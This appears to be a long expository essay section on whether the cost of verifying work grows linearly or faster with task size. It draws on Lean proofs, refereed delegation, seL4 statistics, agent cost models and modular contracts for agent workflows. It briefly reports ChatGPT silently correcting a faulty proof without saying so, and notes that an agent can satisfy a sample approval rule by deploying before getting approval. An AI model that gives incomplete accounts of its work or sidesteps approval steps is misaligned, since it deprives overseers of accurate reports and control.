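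To know what a theorem means, a person has to read its statement and every definition behind it, but not the proof. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, and compiling it took a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, yet the statement takes two lines. For other theorems, most of the reading is in the definitions. The company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, about 5,600 of which contain definitions that affect what the theorem means. The Xena Project's author had not met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list. The best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it, since a wrong list would probably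 have made the theorem false.

The work left for people therefore grows with the number of new definitions, which may have little to do with the length of the proof. Later readers don't need to recheck definitions that many people have already checked, such as those in mathlib.

It also helps if a person, rather than the AI, writes the statement to be proved. According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, a tool called Comparator can then check that the AI's file uses the same statement and definitions as the person's file, that the proof relies only on permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends Comparator for any proof that might be malicious, including all unreviewed AI-generated proofs. Comparator would not have exposed Karazoupis's trick, though, because the misleading part was the statement.

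A check in Lean also covers only the Lean version of an argument. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof with its Lean version and found that they differ. In one lemma, the written proof bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the Lean version needs five and reaches its bound by a different calculation. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they do not say that the written proof is wrong. But a mathematician who builds on the written version of the lemma is relying on a bound that no kernel has checked. In a simpler test, Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a faulty proof of a true statement about a cubic polynomial and asked for a Lean version. ChatGPT returned a correct proof without mentioning that it had fixed the error.

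### Finding one wrong step in 20 rounds

A kernel reads the whole proof, so its work grows at least as fast as the proof's length. A judge can do far less work when two parties have each carried out the same computation and disagree about the result. Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum developed a method for settling such disagreements, called *refereed delegation*, in papers from 2011 and 2013.

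Suppose a company pays two cloud providers to run the same million-step computation and receives two different answers. The providers agree on the state at the start and disagree on the state at the end. The judge asks both for their state after step 500,000. If the states match, the judge searches the second half, and otherwise the first. Each round halves the stretch of disputed steps and preserves an invariant: the providers agree at its beginning and disagree at its end. If one provider made a mistake at step 700,000 that affected everything after it, the search goes like this:

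| Round | State compared after step | Result | Stretch still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | same | 500,000 to 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 750,000 | different | 500,000 to 750,000 |
| 3 | 625,000 | same | 625,000 to 750,000 |
| 4 | 687,500 | same | 687,500 to 750,000 |
| ... | ... | ... | ... |
| 20 | 700,000 | different | 699,999 to 700,000 |

After 20 rounds, one step is left, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. The judge carries out that step from the state both providers accept and sees which provider got it wrong. A computation of a billion steps would need 30 rounds. Because states can be very large, the providers send short cryptographic fingerprints of them. The judge needs to see only the parts of the state that the disputed step uses.

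The judge's work grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, but the total work does not, since both providers still run the entire computation. The method also requires at least one provider to be honest, meaning that it carries out every step correctly. If both make the same mistake, no dispute arises and the mistake goes undetected. If they make different mistakes, the judge may catch one and accept the other's wrong answer.

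One honest party among many is enough to establish the correct result, because it wins every dispute. Voting needs many more participants to be right, which is why the vote on Colombian law missed some answers that at least one model had right. A referee could have identified those answers if legal reasoning consisted of steps with exact rules. Proposals for debate between AI systems try to extend this method to arguments without such rules.

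*Refereed Learning* (2025) describes refereed delegation protocols as simpler and significantly more efficient than protocols for a single untrusted party. One of the 2013 protocols is in commercial use, where it gives competing parties a reason to be truthful.

*Incrementally verifiable computation*, which Paul Valiant introduced in 2008, removes the need for a second party. After each step, the computer produces the new state and a short cryptographic proof that every step so far followed the rules. To extend the proof, it proves only that the previous state came with a valid proof and that the latest step was correct. The recipient checks the final proof, which stays short however many steps came before it. Its security assumes that forging a proof would take an infeasible amount of computation. Producing the proofs usually takes far more work than the computation itself, but for a fixed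 kind of step this extra work grows roughly linearly with the number of steps.

The *PCP theorem* (short for "probabilistically checkable proofs"), proved in the early 1990s, shows that anyone can rewrite a formal proof, without making it unmanageably longer, so that a checker who reads only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits will reject a false claim at least half the time. Twenty independent repetitions reduce the chance of missing a false claim to less than one in a million. A commenter on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) suggests that Lean has made the theorem obsolete for checking proofs. This is a fair point in practice, since a kernel can read all of mathlib in about a minute.

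### Rules, states and goals

All these methods need an exact rule for each step. Arithmetic, database updates and moves in Towers of Hanoi have one. A call to a language model can have one too, if the run records the model, its input and every random choice, so that someone else can repeat the call and get the same text. But this rule can only be used to check whether the model produced that text. A valid cryptographic proof could certify that a model recommended a particular design for the online shop's checkout even if the design was bad.

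For computations, the parties must also be able to write down the whole state. An agent that reads web pages depends on text that may change, so the run has to save each page as the agent saw it. If two honest runs start from different versions of a page, a referee will find the step where they diverge but no mistake in it. A proof meets this condition more easily because everything a line depends on is already in the file.

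Someone must also state the goal formally. The Navier–Stokes problem was unusually well specified, because the Clay Mathematics Institute had named it a prize problem in 2000 and published an official formulation with four alternatives. The two theorems in OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the collection of Lean code that accompanies the proof, correspond to the alternatives labelled C and D, so mathematicians could compare the code with a text that specialists had studied for 26 years. A week-long task for an AI agent more often begins with a few sentences from a manager. Engineers sometimes write formal goals for software, and the same kernels can check proofs that a program meets them, but someone must first produce both the goal and the proof.

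## The case that cost grows faster than the task

Proofs about software also provide the best evidence for the opposite view, that cost grows faster than the task. A checker can verify a finished proof one line at a time, but whoever writes the proof must work out which facts about the whole system make each line true. A larger system has more such facts, and more steps that could break each of them. If both grow in proportion to the system, the work grows with their product, and so with the square of the system's size.

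In *Composition: A Way to Make Proofs Harder*, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport (1998) argued that proving a system's properties component by component usually takes more work than proving them directly for the whole system. His main example is a digital clock.

### A step that looks right

Suppose a specification describes a clock that shows only the hour. The hour starts as a number from 1 to 12. Each time it changes, it goes up by one, except that 12 is followed by 1. An engineer builds a clock that also shows minutes and computes the next hour differently, by dividing the current hour by 12 and adding 1 to the remainder. To prove that this clock meets the specification, someone has to show that the specification allows every step the clock can take.

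The step that changes the hour seems correct for 7 and 12. From 7, both rules give 8. From 12, the remainder is 0, so both rules give 1. But a proof that treats the rules as equivalent is wrong, because from 25 the specification's rule gives 26 and the engineer's rule gives 2. The clock never shows 25, but proving that requires looking at the whole run, not just this step.

The missing fact is an invariant, namely that the hour is always between 1 and 12. This is true at the start, and every step preserves it, including the steps that change only the minutes. Once someone has proved the invariant, they can complete the proof about the hour. The checks are still local, but each now relies on a fact that someone had to find by thinking about the entire clock, and every step needs an extra check that it preserves that fact.

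For a clock, this takes a few lines. But in general, Lamport counts finding the invariant and proving that every step preserves it among the hard parts of a proof. In a later note on *Composition*, he gives the example of mutual exclusion, the requirement that two processes never use the same resource at once. Neither process can have this property by itself. He writes that the way to prove it is to find a global invariant and show that each process's actions maintain it.

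### What splitting adds

Lamport also divides the clock into an hour process and a minute process. The two displays do not change at exactly the same moment, so between 8:59 and 9:00 the clock briefly shows 8:00 or 9:59. The minutes must not advance past 00 until the hour has changed, so each process keeps a flag that the other reads.

A specification of the hour process alone does not limit the minutes or their flag, and no real process works correctly when everything around it can behave arbitrarily. A separate proof about each process therefore needs a written assumption about the other, and these assumptions make up half of a contract.

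Someone then has to prove that the assumptions hold. Doing so from the full details of both processes means reasoning about the whole system again, which splitting the proof was meant to avoid. A *decomposition theorem* lets the prover derive the assumptions from the processes' high-level specifications instead, which are usually much simpler. In its simple form, the theorem covers only properties of the kind "nothing bad ever happens", and it restricts which variables each process and its surroundings may change. Lamport argues that even in the best case, the prover does exactly the same steps as in a direct proof, and must also write the assumptions and check the theorem's conditions.

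Lamport thinks splitting a system into parts is worth the bother when a computer does much of the work. A model checker may be able to handle each part but not the whole system, and the human reasoning it replaces then far outweighs the extra work of splitting. His example is a hardware multiplier that he and R. P. Kurshan verified in 1993. Engineers also have to reason separately about a component they will use in several systems, because there is no single whole to reason about.

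This argument gives reason to doubt that splitting work reduces the total number of proof steps, but it leaves out other reasons for splitting. Ten people can prove ten parts at the same time, and a mistake in one part need not spoil the others.

Lamport then proposes two "empirical laws". The length of a proof is proportional to the length of the system's detailed specification multiplied by the length of the invariant, and the length of the invariant is proportional to the length of the specification. Together, the laws imply that proof length grows with the square of specification length. He compares an algorithm with a 50-line specification to the memory system of a new computer, whose specification took 1,900 lines, 38 times as many. Based on experience rather than measurement, he expects the second proof to be about 1,500 times as long as the first. He also thinks that a clever new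 abstraction will rarely shorten a proof by more than a factor of five. If the quadratic law is right, making the system 2.2 times as large would cancel out a fivefold reduction.

### The seL4 kernel

Measurements came later, mostly from seL4, an operating system kernel. Such a kernel is the core program that controls how other programs use a computer's memory and devices, and is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant. In 2009, researchers in Australia used Isabelle, a proof assistant similar to Lean, to finish proving that seL4's code, written in C, does what its specification requires. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* puts the proof at 200,000 lines, or about 3,500 printed pages, for 7,500 lines of verified C. Verifying the C code exposed 144 bugs, after testing and student projects had found 16.

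*Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) puts the effort at about 20 person-years over four years. Gernot Heiser, who helped to create seL4, disputes how people use this figure. In *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), he points out that it includes a large amount of work on reusable libraries, and that the proof of seL4 itself took 11 person-years. He also notes that people wrote only 165,000 of the 200,000 lines, and software generated the rest. The figure of 20 is a fair measure of the effort a first project of this kind takes, but 11 is better for working out how effort grows with size, because a team builds the libraries only once.

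Klein and colleagues summarise three studies of how the parts of this project relate in size:

- The specification and the code grow together linearly. Across the kernel's system calls, the correlation between the length of the more detailed specification and the length of the C code was 0.95.
- Proof length and effort also grow together linearly. Over six parts of the project, R² was 0.914. (R² measures how well a fitted line or curve matches the data, and 1 is a perfect match.)
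- The length of a proof grows with the square of the size of the statement it proves.

Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015) reported the quadratic result in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*. They analysed 15,018 lemmas, with about 215,000 lines of proof, from six projects. Four were parts of the seL4 work, and the other two came from the Archive of Formal Proofs, a public library of Isabelle proofs. They measured the size of a statement by the number of different definitions it uses, directly or through other definitions. They measured the size of a proof by its total lines, including the proofs of every lemma it relies on, so that a two-line corollary of a theorem with a very long proof would not count as easy.

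Together, these results suggest that the effort of proving a system correct grows with the square of its size. Klein and colleagues draw this conclusion cautiously because the three studies measured different things. One compared system calls, another large bodies of proof, and the third lemmas. Nobody has shown that the size of a lemma's statement, as Matichuk and colleagues count it, grows with the length of a system's specification.

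### How far the quadratic law reaches

The fit depends on an adjustment. Engineers often state lemmas in more detail than the proof requires, so Matichuk and colleagues also calculated an "idealised" size that leaves out any definition the proof never uses. In *Mining the Archive of Formal Proofs*, Blanchette, Haslbeck and colleagues report an R² of 0.35 with the raw size and 0.71 with the idealised size for JinjaThreads, a formal model of a dialect of Java. The adjustment is reasonable, but nobody knows exactly which definitions to leave out until the proof is finished. It may also make the fit look better than it is, because a longer proof has more chances to use each definition.

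Blanchette and colleagues repeated the analysis on the whole archive, which then had 215 articles. About half had an R² below 0.5 or too little data to fit a curve, 50 fell between 0.5 and 0.7, and 50 were above 0.7. The articles that fitted best were mainly about software verification, so the law works better in the area that matters here than for proofs in general, where it does poorly. Even among those articles, the coefficient of the squared term ranged from 0.07 to 21.29, a factor of about 300, so the curve for one project is little help in predicting the effort the next will take.

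"Quadratic" can also suggest steeper growth than the data contain. The curve that Blanchette and colleagues fitted to JinjaThreads is

proof lines = 0.12*x*² + 16.48*x* + 283.49

where *x* is the idealised size of the statement. Going from 100 definitions to 200 raises the expected proof from about 3,100 lines to 8,400, a factor of 2.7. Going from 200 to 400 raises it by a factor of 3.1. The factor approaches four only for very large statements.

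A bigger problem is that these studies compare lemmas within a project, not small systems with large ones. They count the full length of shared lemmas toward the size of each theorem that relies on them, although the team wrote those lemmas only once. The data therefore support the claim that broad statements rest on disproportionately large amounts of proof, but do not establish that a system twice as large takes four times as much work to verify.

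Heiser's figures allow a rough comparison between systems:

| System | Lines of specification | Lines of proof | Proof lines per line of specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| CertiKOS | 1,400 | 95,000 | 68 |
| SeKVM | 1,700 | 24,000 | 14 |
| Ironclad | 3,500 | 33,000 | 9.5 |
| seL4 | 4,900 | 165,000 | 34 |

The specification of seL4 is 2.9 times as long as SeKVM's, and its proof is 6.9 times as long. Quadratic growth would predict a proof 8.3 times as long and linear growth one 2.9 times as long, so the result is much closer to quadratic. But CertiKOS has the shortest specification and the second-longest proof, which fits neither prediction. Ironclad's proof is short partly because automatic provers did much of the proving. Heiser himself warns against drawing strong conclusions from so few systems.

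### Code that shares state

Heiser nevertheless finds the quadratic result intuitive. Whether a piece of code maintains an invariant depends on how much stored information can affect the code and how much other code can change that information. In the online shop, a new module for returned goods that writes to the stock records could break any invariant about stock, so someone has to check it against all of them. If someone adds a new invariant about stock, they have to check it against every module that writes to those records. Ten operations and ten invariants make 100 combinations to check, and twenty of each make 400.

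The number of checks can be counted in a proof method that Susan Owicki and David Gries published in 1976 for programs that run at the same time. The prover writes an assertion before each instruction, stating what must be true when the program reaches it. Each instruction must make the next assertion in its own program true and must not make any assertion in another program false. Ten programs with ten instructions each need 100 checks of the first condition and 9,000 of the second. Twenty such programs need 200 and 38,000. An instruction cannot falsify an assertion about variables it never changes, so most checks of the second condition are trivial when the programs share few variables, but few are trivial when all the programs use the same ones.

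seL4 is close to that second situation. According to Heiser, almost everything in the kernel is connected to almost everything else, and a large part of the work went into proving global invariants. Klein and colleagues mention a change to less than 5% of the code that forced the team to rework 17% of the proof, though other changes had more limited effects. Heiser doubts that dividing seL4 into modules would make it much cheaper to verify, and jokes that a microkernel (a kernel kept as small as possible, like seL4) is what remains after someone has pulled all the easy parts out. This makes seL4 good evidence about tightly connected code and weaker evidence about software in general, since its designers deliberately left the easily separable parts to other programs.

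### Agents that start again from the beginning

A different argument for fast-growing costs concerns AI agents and has nothing to do with proofs. Stakenborg (2026), in *Agent Economics*, a forum post, starts from Toby Ord's analysis of agents' success rates, which suggested that they fall with the length of the task in the way radioactive material decays. If an agent completes half of all five-hour tasks, it completes a quarter of ten-hour tasks. When an attempt fails, someone has to run the task again, so the expected number of attempts grows exponentially:

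attempts per success = 2^(task length / half-life)

With a half-life of five hours and a person who costs $150 an hour, *Agent Economics* gives these costs:

| Task length | Attempts per success | Cost with an agent | Cost with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 1.7 | $195 | $600 |
| 8 hours | 3.0 | $597 | $1,200 |
| 16 hours | 9.2 | $3,286 | $2,400 |
| 40 hours | 256 | $243,000 | $6,000 |

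The post caps the cost of human oversight at four hours, so nearly all this growth comes from paying for failed attempts. After a comment from Ord, Stakenborg published a second version in which agents that get through the early part of a task become less likely to fail later. A 40-hour task then takes about 20 attempts instead of 256. This version also includes the cost of having a person review every attempt, which it assumes takes a fifth of the time a person would need to do the task. Review accounts for about $23,400 of the $37,200 total for a 40-hour task. Doubling the task to 80 hours makes the total nearly 13 times as large, at about $476,000.

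In this model, the work of reviewing one attempt grows linearly with the length of the task. Total review work grows faster because longer tasks need more attempts, not because their parts interact. The conclusion therefore depends on the model's assumptions about how often agents fail and what happens when they do.

The five-hour half-life is already out of date. With the 27-hour horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported, even the first, harsher version of the model predicts only 2.8 attempts for a 40-hour task. But longer horizons only postpone the problem, since a 160-hour task would still take about 61 attempts.

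The assumption that a failed agent starts again from the beginning matters more. *Agent Economics* considers splitting the task but lists three drawbacks: the pieces must be coordinated, context is lost between them, and some work, such as designing a system's architecture, does not divide cleanly. It concludes that splitting lowers the cost of a 24-hour task from 4.3 times what a person would cost to between one and two times. The post's figures suggest a larger saving. Six four-hour pieces at $195 each, plus five handoffs at the stated $15, come to about $1,240, or roughly a third of the $3,600 for a person. The lost context could account for the difference, but the post does not estimate its cost.

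The second version goes further and concludes that splitting a long plan among agents is worse than letting one agent keep trying. With a half-life of 40 hours, a single agent completes a 160-hour plan in 16.1% of attempts. If ten agents each take a 16-hour piece, all ten succeed in only 2.6% of cases. But this comparison gives each of the ten agents only one try. If someone can tell which pieces failed and repeat only those, the ten pieces need about 14 attempts in total, or 230 hours of agent work. Repeating the whole plan until it succeeds takes about 1,000 hours. In this model, reliable local checks make the total work grow almost linearly with the length of the plan, as they did for MAKER.

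A fixed price per handoff is an optimistic assumption. *The Headless Firm* (2026), a theory of how AI changes the structure of companies, argues from the history of software built from separate services that such systems fail when the cost of coordination grows faster than the number of connections between the parts. The causes it lists include delays, partial failures and data formats that drift apart. $15 might cover a handoff between two neighbours in a chain of tasks, but it probably will not cover checking that one piece fits with twenty others.

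### When people no longer write the proof

The main reply to the evidence from seL4 is that it comes from proofs that people wrote by hand. Heiser notes that Matichuk and colleagues studied only such proofs, so their result may not hold for automatic provers. If the quadratic law did hold between systems, a system ten times the size of seL4 would need about 16.5 million lines of proof and 1,100 person-years, which no software company would pay for. But Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem already runs to 13 million lines. A line of Lean and a line of Isabelle do not contain the same amount of mathematics, but the comparison suggests that length alone is no longer an obstacle. AI systems have also begun to write proofs about software. Lamport's own exception applies here, since he accepts the extra work of splitting when a computer can do it.

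Checking such a proof also takes little compute. If the proof's length grows quadratically with the size of the system, so does the checking time, but with a checker that can read all of mathlib in about a minute, this growth only matters for extremely large systems.

It is less clear how much computing an AI needs to write the proof. The people who verified seL4 spent about the same effort per line on long proofs as on short ones. An AI might need more computing per line for longer proofs, because it has to search for the invariants, and the search could grow faster than the proof.

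People would still have to read the specification, and Klein and colleagues found that it grows linearly with the code (4,900 lines for seL4's 8,500 lines of code). They suggest proving shorter, more standard properties about the specification, such as that no program can change data without permission. Readers could then concentrate on a few such statements, which need not get longer as the system grows.

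None of this helps with ordinary software that has no formal specification. In such software, one part can still break something another part depends on, and no proof checker will reject the result.

Klein and colleagues tried to reduce the effort of verification in a different way, by changing how people write the code. They designed Cogent, a language whose compiler produces C code along with a proof that it matches the original program. They used Cogent to build a file system and verified two of its main operations. Verification took about 0.69 person-months per 100 lines of Cogent, compared with 1.65 person-months per 100 lines of C in seL4. The comparison is somewhat biased towards Cogent, because the file system proof is incomplete and finishing it might reveal further invariants. Part of the reduction comes from a rule that prevents two parts of a program from holding references to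 the same changeable object. The seL4 team had to prove that objects in memory did not overlap, but Cogent's compiler handles this, so programmers have fewer invariants to prove.

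## The case that it depends on the interfaces between the parts

According to the third view, which extends the idea behind Cogent to checking in general, the effort of checking grows nearly linearly with the size of the task only if narrow, written contracts limit how the parts can affect one another. On this view, MAKER's chain of moves and the seL4 proof are at opposite ends of a scale of how much the parts can affect one another.

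### Rooms, cubicles and hidden decisions

The idea goes back at least to the economist Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), which describes a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Good insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within a room even out in a few hours, while the rooms take days to reach a common temperature. Over a few hours, the other rooms have almost no effect on a given room. Over several days they do matter, but only through their average temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough to predict what happens. Simon called such a system *nearly decomposable*.

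Like the thermometer, a contract replaces everything inside a component with the few facts that matter outside it. But software interfaces have to be exact as well as narrow, because a small mistake can have a large effect, unlike a small leak of heat between rooms. In the online shop, one misread unit turned 40 euros into 40 cents.

Simon also gives the example of a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. Opening it blindly takes about 50 billion billion tries. If each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, a burglar can set the dials one at a time and needs about 500 tries. The click is a local check, and it works only because the right setting of one dial doesn't depend on the others.

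Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, asked how programmers should divide a program into modules. His example is a program that takes lines of text, rotates each line so that every word comes first once, and prints all the results in alphabetical order. The usual design has a module for each stage: reading, rotating, sorting and printing. All of them work directly on the same stored text, so they all depend on its format. In Parnas's alternative, each module hides one design decision that might change. Only the storage module depends on how the text is stored, and the others call it to get a particular character of a particular word.

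Changing the storage format means changing every module in the usual design, but only one in the alternative. Changing how the program records the rotated lines affects three modules in the usual design and one in the alternative. Parnas called his principle *information hiding*. His evidence is a program that a good programmer could write in a week or two. He admits that his judgment of which version is easier to understand is subjective, but the number of modules each change affects is objective.

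Parnas warned against making each stage of processing a module, which is how people usually divide work among AI agents. Dividing by stage does no harm in Towers of Hanoi, where little passes from one step to the next. But in a week of software development, later steps depend on decisions scattered through the earlier ones, and dividing by stage leaves all those decisions exposed to the other modules.

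### From one procedure to two components

Hiding a decision helps a checker only if the contract states everything that other parts rely on. The standard method for checking parts against such contracts is *assume–guarantee reasoning*, and its simplest form covers a single procedure. A *precondition* states what must be true when the procedure starts, and a *postcondition* states what will be true when it ends. For the shop's charging procedure, the whole number of cents is the precondition and the single charge is the postcondition. Logicians write this as

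{P} C {Q}

which means that if P holds and the program C runs to its end, Q holds afterwards.

A reviewer checking the charging procedure assumes the precondition and shows that the postcondition follows. To check the code that calls it, a reviewer shows that the precondition holds when the call is made, and can then rely on the postcondition without reading the procedure. If ten procedures run in sequence, each postcondition has to imply the next precondition, which adds nine checks.

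Components that run at the same time can affect each other mid-run, so conditions at the start and end are not enough. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) describes a more general form of specification, in which a component guarantees certain behaviour throughout its run as long as its surroundings meet stated assumptions.

The easy case is the one where only one component relies on the other. Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2008), in *Learning to divide and conquer*, give a rule for proving that two components, M₁ and M₂, together have a property P:

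1. Show that M₁ ensures P in any surroundings that satisfy an assumption A.
2. Show that M₂ satisfies A, whatever its own surroundings do.

This saves work because nobody has to examine both components at once. If each component has 1,000 possible states, the pair has up to a million combinations. If A takes only ten states to describe, each of the two checks covers at most 10,000 combinations, or 20,000 in total (ignoring the states needed to describe P). But if A takes 1,000 states to describe, each check covers up to a million, so splitting the proof can double the work. This is consistent with what Păsăreanu and colleagues observed, that the method works particularly well for systems with small interfaces.

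### When each part relies on the other

Suppose component C keeps its guarantee as long as D keeps its own, and D keeps its guarantee as long as C does. Abadi and Lamport use two one-line programs to show that both guarantees then hold in some cases but not in others. One program repeatedly copies the variable *d* into *c*, and the other repeatedly copies *c* into *d*. Both variables start at 0.

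Suppose one program's contract guarantees that *c* is always 0, assuming that *d* is, and the other's guarantees that *d* is always 0, assuming that *c* is. Both programs fulfil their contracts, and both variables stay at 0. Now suppose the guarantees are that *c* will eventually be 1, assuming that *d* will, and that *d* will eventually be 1, assuming that *c* will. Both programs still fulfil their contracts, because each would copy a 1 if the other produced it. But neither ever produces the first 1, just as two people who each promise to pay once the other has paid may never pay. Both variables therefore stay at 0, and both guarantees fail.

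A program can violate "always 0" only at a particular moment, when it changes its variable to something else. Until the first such change, the other program had kept its guarantee, so the program that made the change broke its contract. If both programs fulfil their contracts, there is no first violation, and therefore no violation at all. This argument doesn't work for "eventually 1", because that guarantee never fails at a particular moment.

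Circular reliance is easiest to justify when the assumptions are *safety properties*, meaning properties that can fail only at a particular moment. Each component's contract must also require it to keep its guarantee until *after* its surroundings have broken the assumption. Otherwise both components could fail at the same moment without either breaking its contract.

### A two-part example in full

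Abadi and Lamport apply this reasoning to a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, *a* and *b*. Process A subtracts *b* from *a* whenever *a* is larger, and process B subtracts *a* from *b* whenever *b* is larger. Starting from 18 and 12, A reduces *a* to 6, then B reduces *b* to 6, which is the answer. The greatest common divisor is an invariant because neither subtraction changes it, so if the numbers become equal, they must equal that divisor.

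This simple version treats comparing and subtracting as one instantaneous step. In a more realistic version, A copies *b*, compares *a* with the copy, and then subtracts the copy from *a* if *a* is larger. B does the same with a copy of *a*. The aim is to prove that the realistic processes do only what the simple ones allow.

A cannot ensure this alone. If it copies *b* when *b* is 12, and something then changes *b* to 5, A will subtract 12 where the simple version would subtract 5. A therefore has to assume that *b* does not change while *a* is larger than *b*. B has to assume that *a* does not change while *b* is larger than *a*. The proof then takes three checks:

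1. **A, under its assumption.** A subtracts only if *a* is larger than the copy. Only A can change *a*, so *a* was already larger than *b* when A made the copy. By the assumption, *b* has not changed since, so A subtracts the current value of *b*, as the simple version does.
2. **B, under its assumption.** The argument is the same with *a* and *b* swapped.
3. **The assumptions.** The simple version of B changes *b* only when *b* is larger than *a*, so it never does so while *a* is larger. The simple version of A meets B's assumption for the same reason.

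The third check keeps the work small because it uses only the simple descriptions, so nobody has to consider every order in which the two processes' copying, comparing and subtracting could overlap. If someone later rewrites A, they have to repeat only the first check, as long as A's simple description and assumption stay the same.

A and B rely on each other here, but both assumptions are safety properties, so the argument about the first violation applies. These checks do not prove that the numbers will ever become equal. That is an "eventually" property, and it also depends on both processes continuing to run.

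Abadi and Lamport warn that three checks of this form are not quite enough in general, because all three pass trivially if the descriptions and assumptions contradict themselves. Their theorem has further conditions that rule this out.

### Leaving the rest of memory alone

It is easy to see which variables A and B can change, but this is often harder in larger programs because two parts can refer to the same memory by different names. Jensen (2014) points out in *Enabling Concise and Modular Specifications in Separation Logic* that people reasoning about such programs need to know what each part leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. If every contract had to list all the data belonging to every other part, the total length of the contracts would grow quadratically with the number of parts.

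*Separation logic* avoids these lists with the *frame rule*:

if {P} C {Q}, then {P ∗ F} C {Q ∗ F}

The star means "and, in a separate piece of memory". P describes the memory that the program C uses, and F, the frame, describes any other memory. Técnico Lisboa's *Software Specification*, a set of course notes, gives an example with two memory cells. A one-line program writes 2 into cell *x*, and its proof mentions only that *x* holds 0 before and 2 afterwards. The frame rule lets us conclude, without further proof, that if a separate cell *y* held 0 before, it still does. Without the word "separate" this could be false, since *x* and *y* might be two names for one cell. The rule also requires that C not modify any variable mentioned in F.

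O'Hearn (2019), in *Separation Logic*, calls the resources a component accesses its *footprint* and explains that the frame rule makes reasoning scale by confining each proof to that footprint. If ten operations each have their own data and each of ten invariants describes only one operation's data, the frame rule reduces the hundred checks of an operation against an invariant to ten. All hundred remain if the ten operations write to the same stock records.

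O'Hearn notes that a version of the logic also handles programs that run at the same time and share memory, but someone then has to state the rules for sharing it. The frame rule also doesn't cover timing, so it would not show that the shop's nightly stock count delays payments.

### How much splitting can save

Heiser uses the quadratic law itself to estimate the benefit of modules. In *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification*, he supposes that the cost of verifying a system is the square of the size *S* of its specification, and that someone splits it into *k* equal modules. The cost becomes

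*k* × (*S*/*k*)² = *S*²/*k*

A specification of size 10 costs 100 to verify in one piece. Five modules of size 2 cost 4 each, or 20 in total.

Heiser calls this argument vastly oversimplified. The modules will not be equally complex, their specifications will almost certainly add up to more than the original, and someone has to prove that the modules together satisfy the specification of the whole system. The effect of the first two problems is easy to calculate for a specification of size 10:

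| Modules | Total size of specifications | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One of size 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Five of size 2 | 10 | 20 |
| One of size 6 and four of size 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Five of size 3 | 15 | 45 |
| Five of size 4.5 | 22.5 | 101 |

The saving disappears when each module's specification grows from 2 to about 4.5, since 5 × 4.47² is about 100. More generally, splitting a system into *k* equal modules stops saving work once the total length of the specifications grows by a factor of the square root of *k*. With 100 modules, splitting would still save work even if the total grew almost tenfold.

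These figures don't include the proof that the modules fit together. With five modules of size 2, that proof can take up to 80 units of work before splitting takes more work than checking the whole task at once. If every pair of modules interacts, the work of that proof grows quadratically with the number of modules.

Dividing the effort by *k* also doesn't make it grow linearly. If the system doubles to size 20 and still has five modules, each has size 4 and the total effort is 80, four times as much as before. If the modules stay at size 2 and their number doubles to ten, the total is 40, twice as much as before. Heiser's formula therefore gives linear growth only when a system grows by adding modules of limited size and the existing contracts do not get longer.

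Heiser excludes seL4 itself from this saving, and he writes that every supposedly similar but simpler or more modular system he has seen is less general, performs worse, or both. He is hardly neutral, since he helped create seL4, but Parnas described a similar trade-off. Parnas's alternative design would run much more slowly if every request for a character required an ordinary procedure call, so he proposed tools that would merge the modules in the finished program. Such tools can remove some of the slowdown caused by narrow interfaces, but they cannot help when a system's parts have to share data to do their job.

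### Contracts for the steps of an agent

Many frameworks for building AI agents represent a task as a graph. Its nodes are steps, such as calling a language model, using a tool or getting a person's approval, and its arrows show which steps can follow which. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that extracts this graph and checks it before the agent runs. In one example, a developer adds a step that drafts replies to ordinary emails but forgets to connect it to the step that sends them. The program finds the dead end and prints the path to it.

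Agentproof checks that a person approves every use of a dangerous tool by removing all the approval steps from the graph and looking for a path that still reaches the tool. For rules about the order of steps, it explores combinations of a step and a stage of the rule. For a given rule, the number of combinations grows linearly with the number of steps. The structural checks took about a tenth of a second on a graph of 5,000 steps, although the time for some of them grew faster than linearly on the largest graphs because of how the program scans the connections.

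Agentproof checks every path through the graph, including paths that no test has tried, but it cannot check what a language model writes along the way. For example, an approval step can be in the right place while the email awaiting approval is nonsense. Xavier and colleagues tested Agentproof on 18 workflows of at most 12 steps, which they wrote themselves, some with deliberate faults. The tests show that Agentproof can find such faults, but not how common they are in practice.

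The rules can also fail to serve their purpose. One sample rule, labelled "deploy approval", requires an approval after each deployment and before the next one. An agent can satisfy this rule by deploying new software first and getting approval afterwards.

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives each step of a workflow a precondition and a postcondition. A language model writes these from the step's instructions, and Lean checks that earlier steps establish everything that later ones require. The proof assumes that whenever a step's preconditions hold, the model can produce a result that meets its postconditions. A plan that passes is therefore consistent, but the agent may still carry it out incorrectly. After a run, Lean4Agent also checks whether the steps met their postconditions, using Lean or ordinary code for exact conditions and a language model as judge for the rest.

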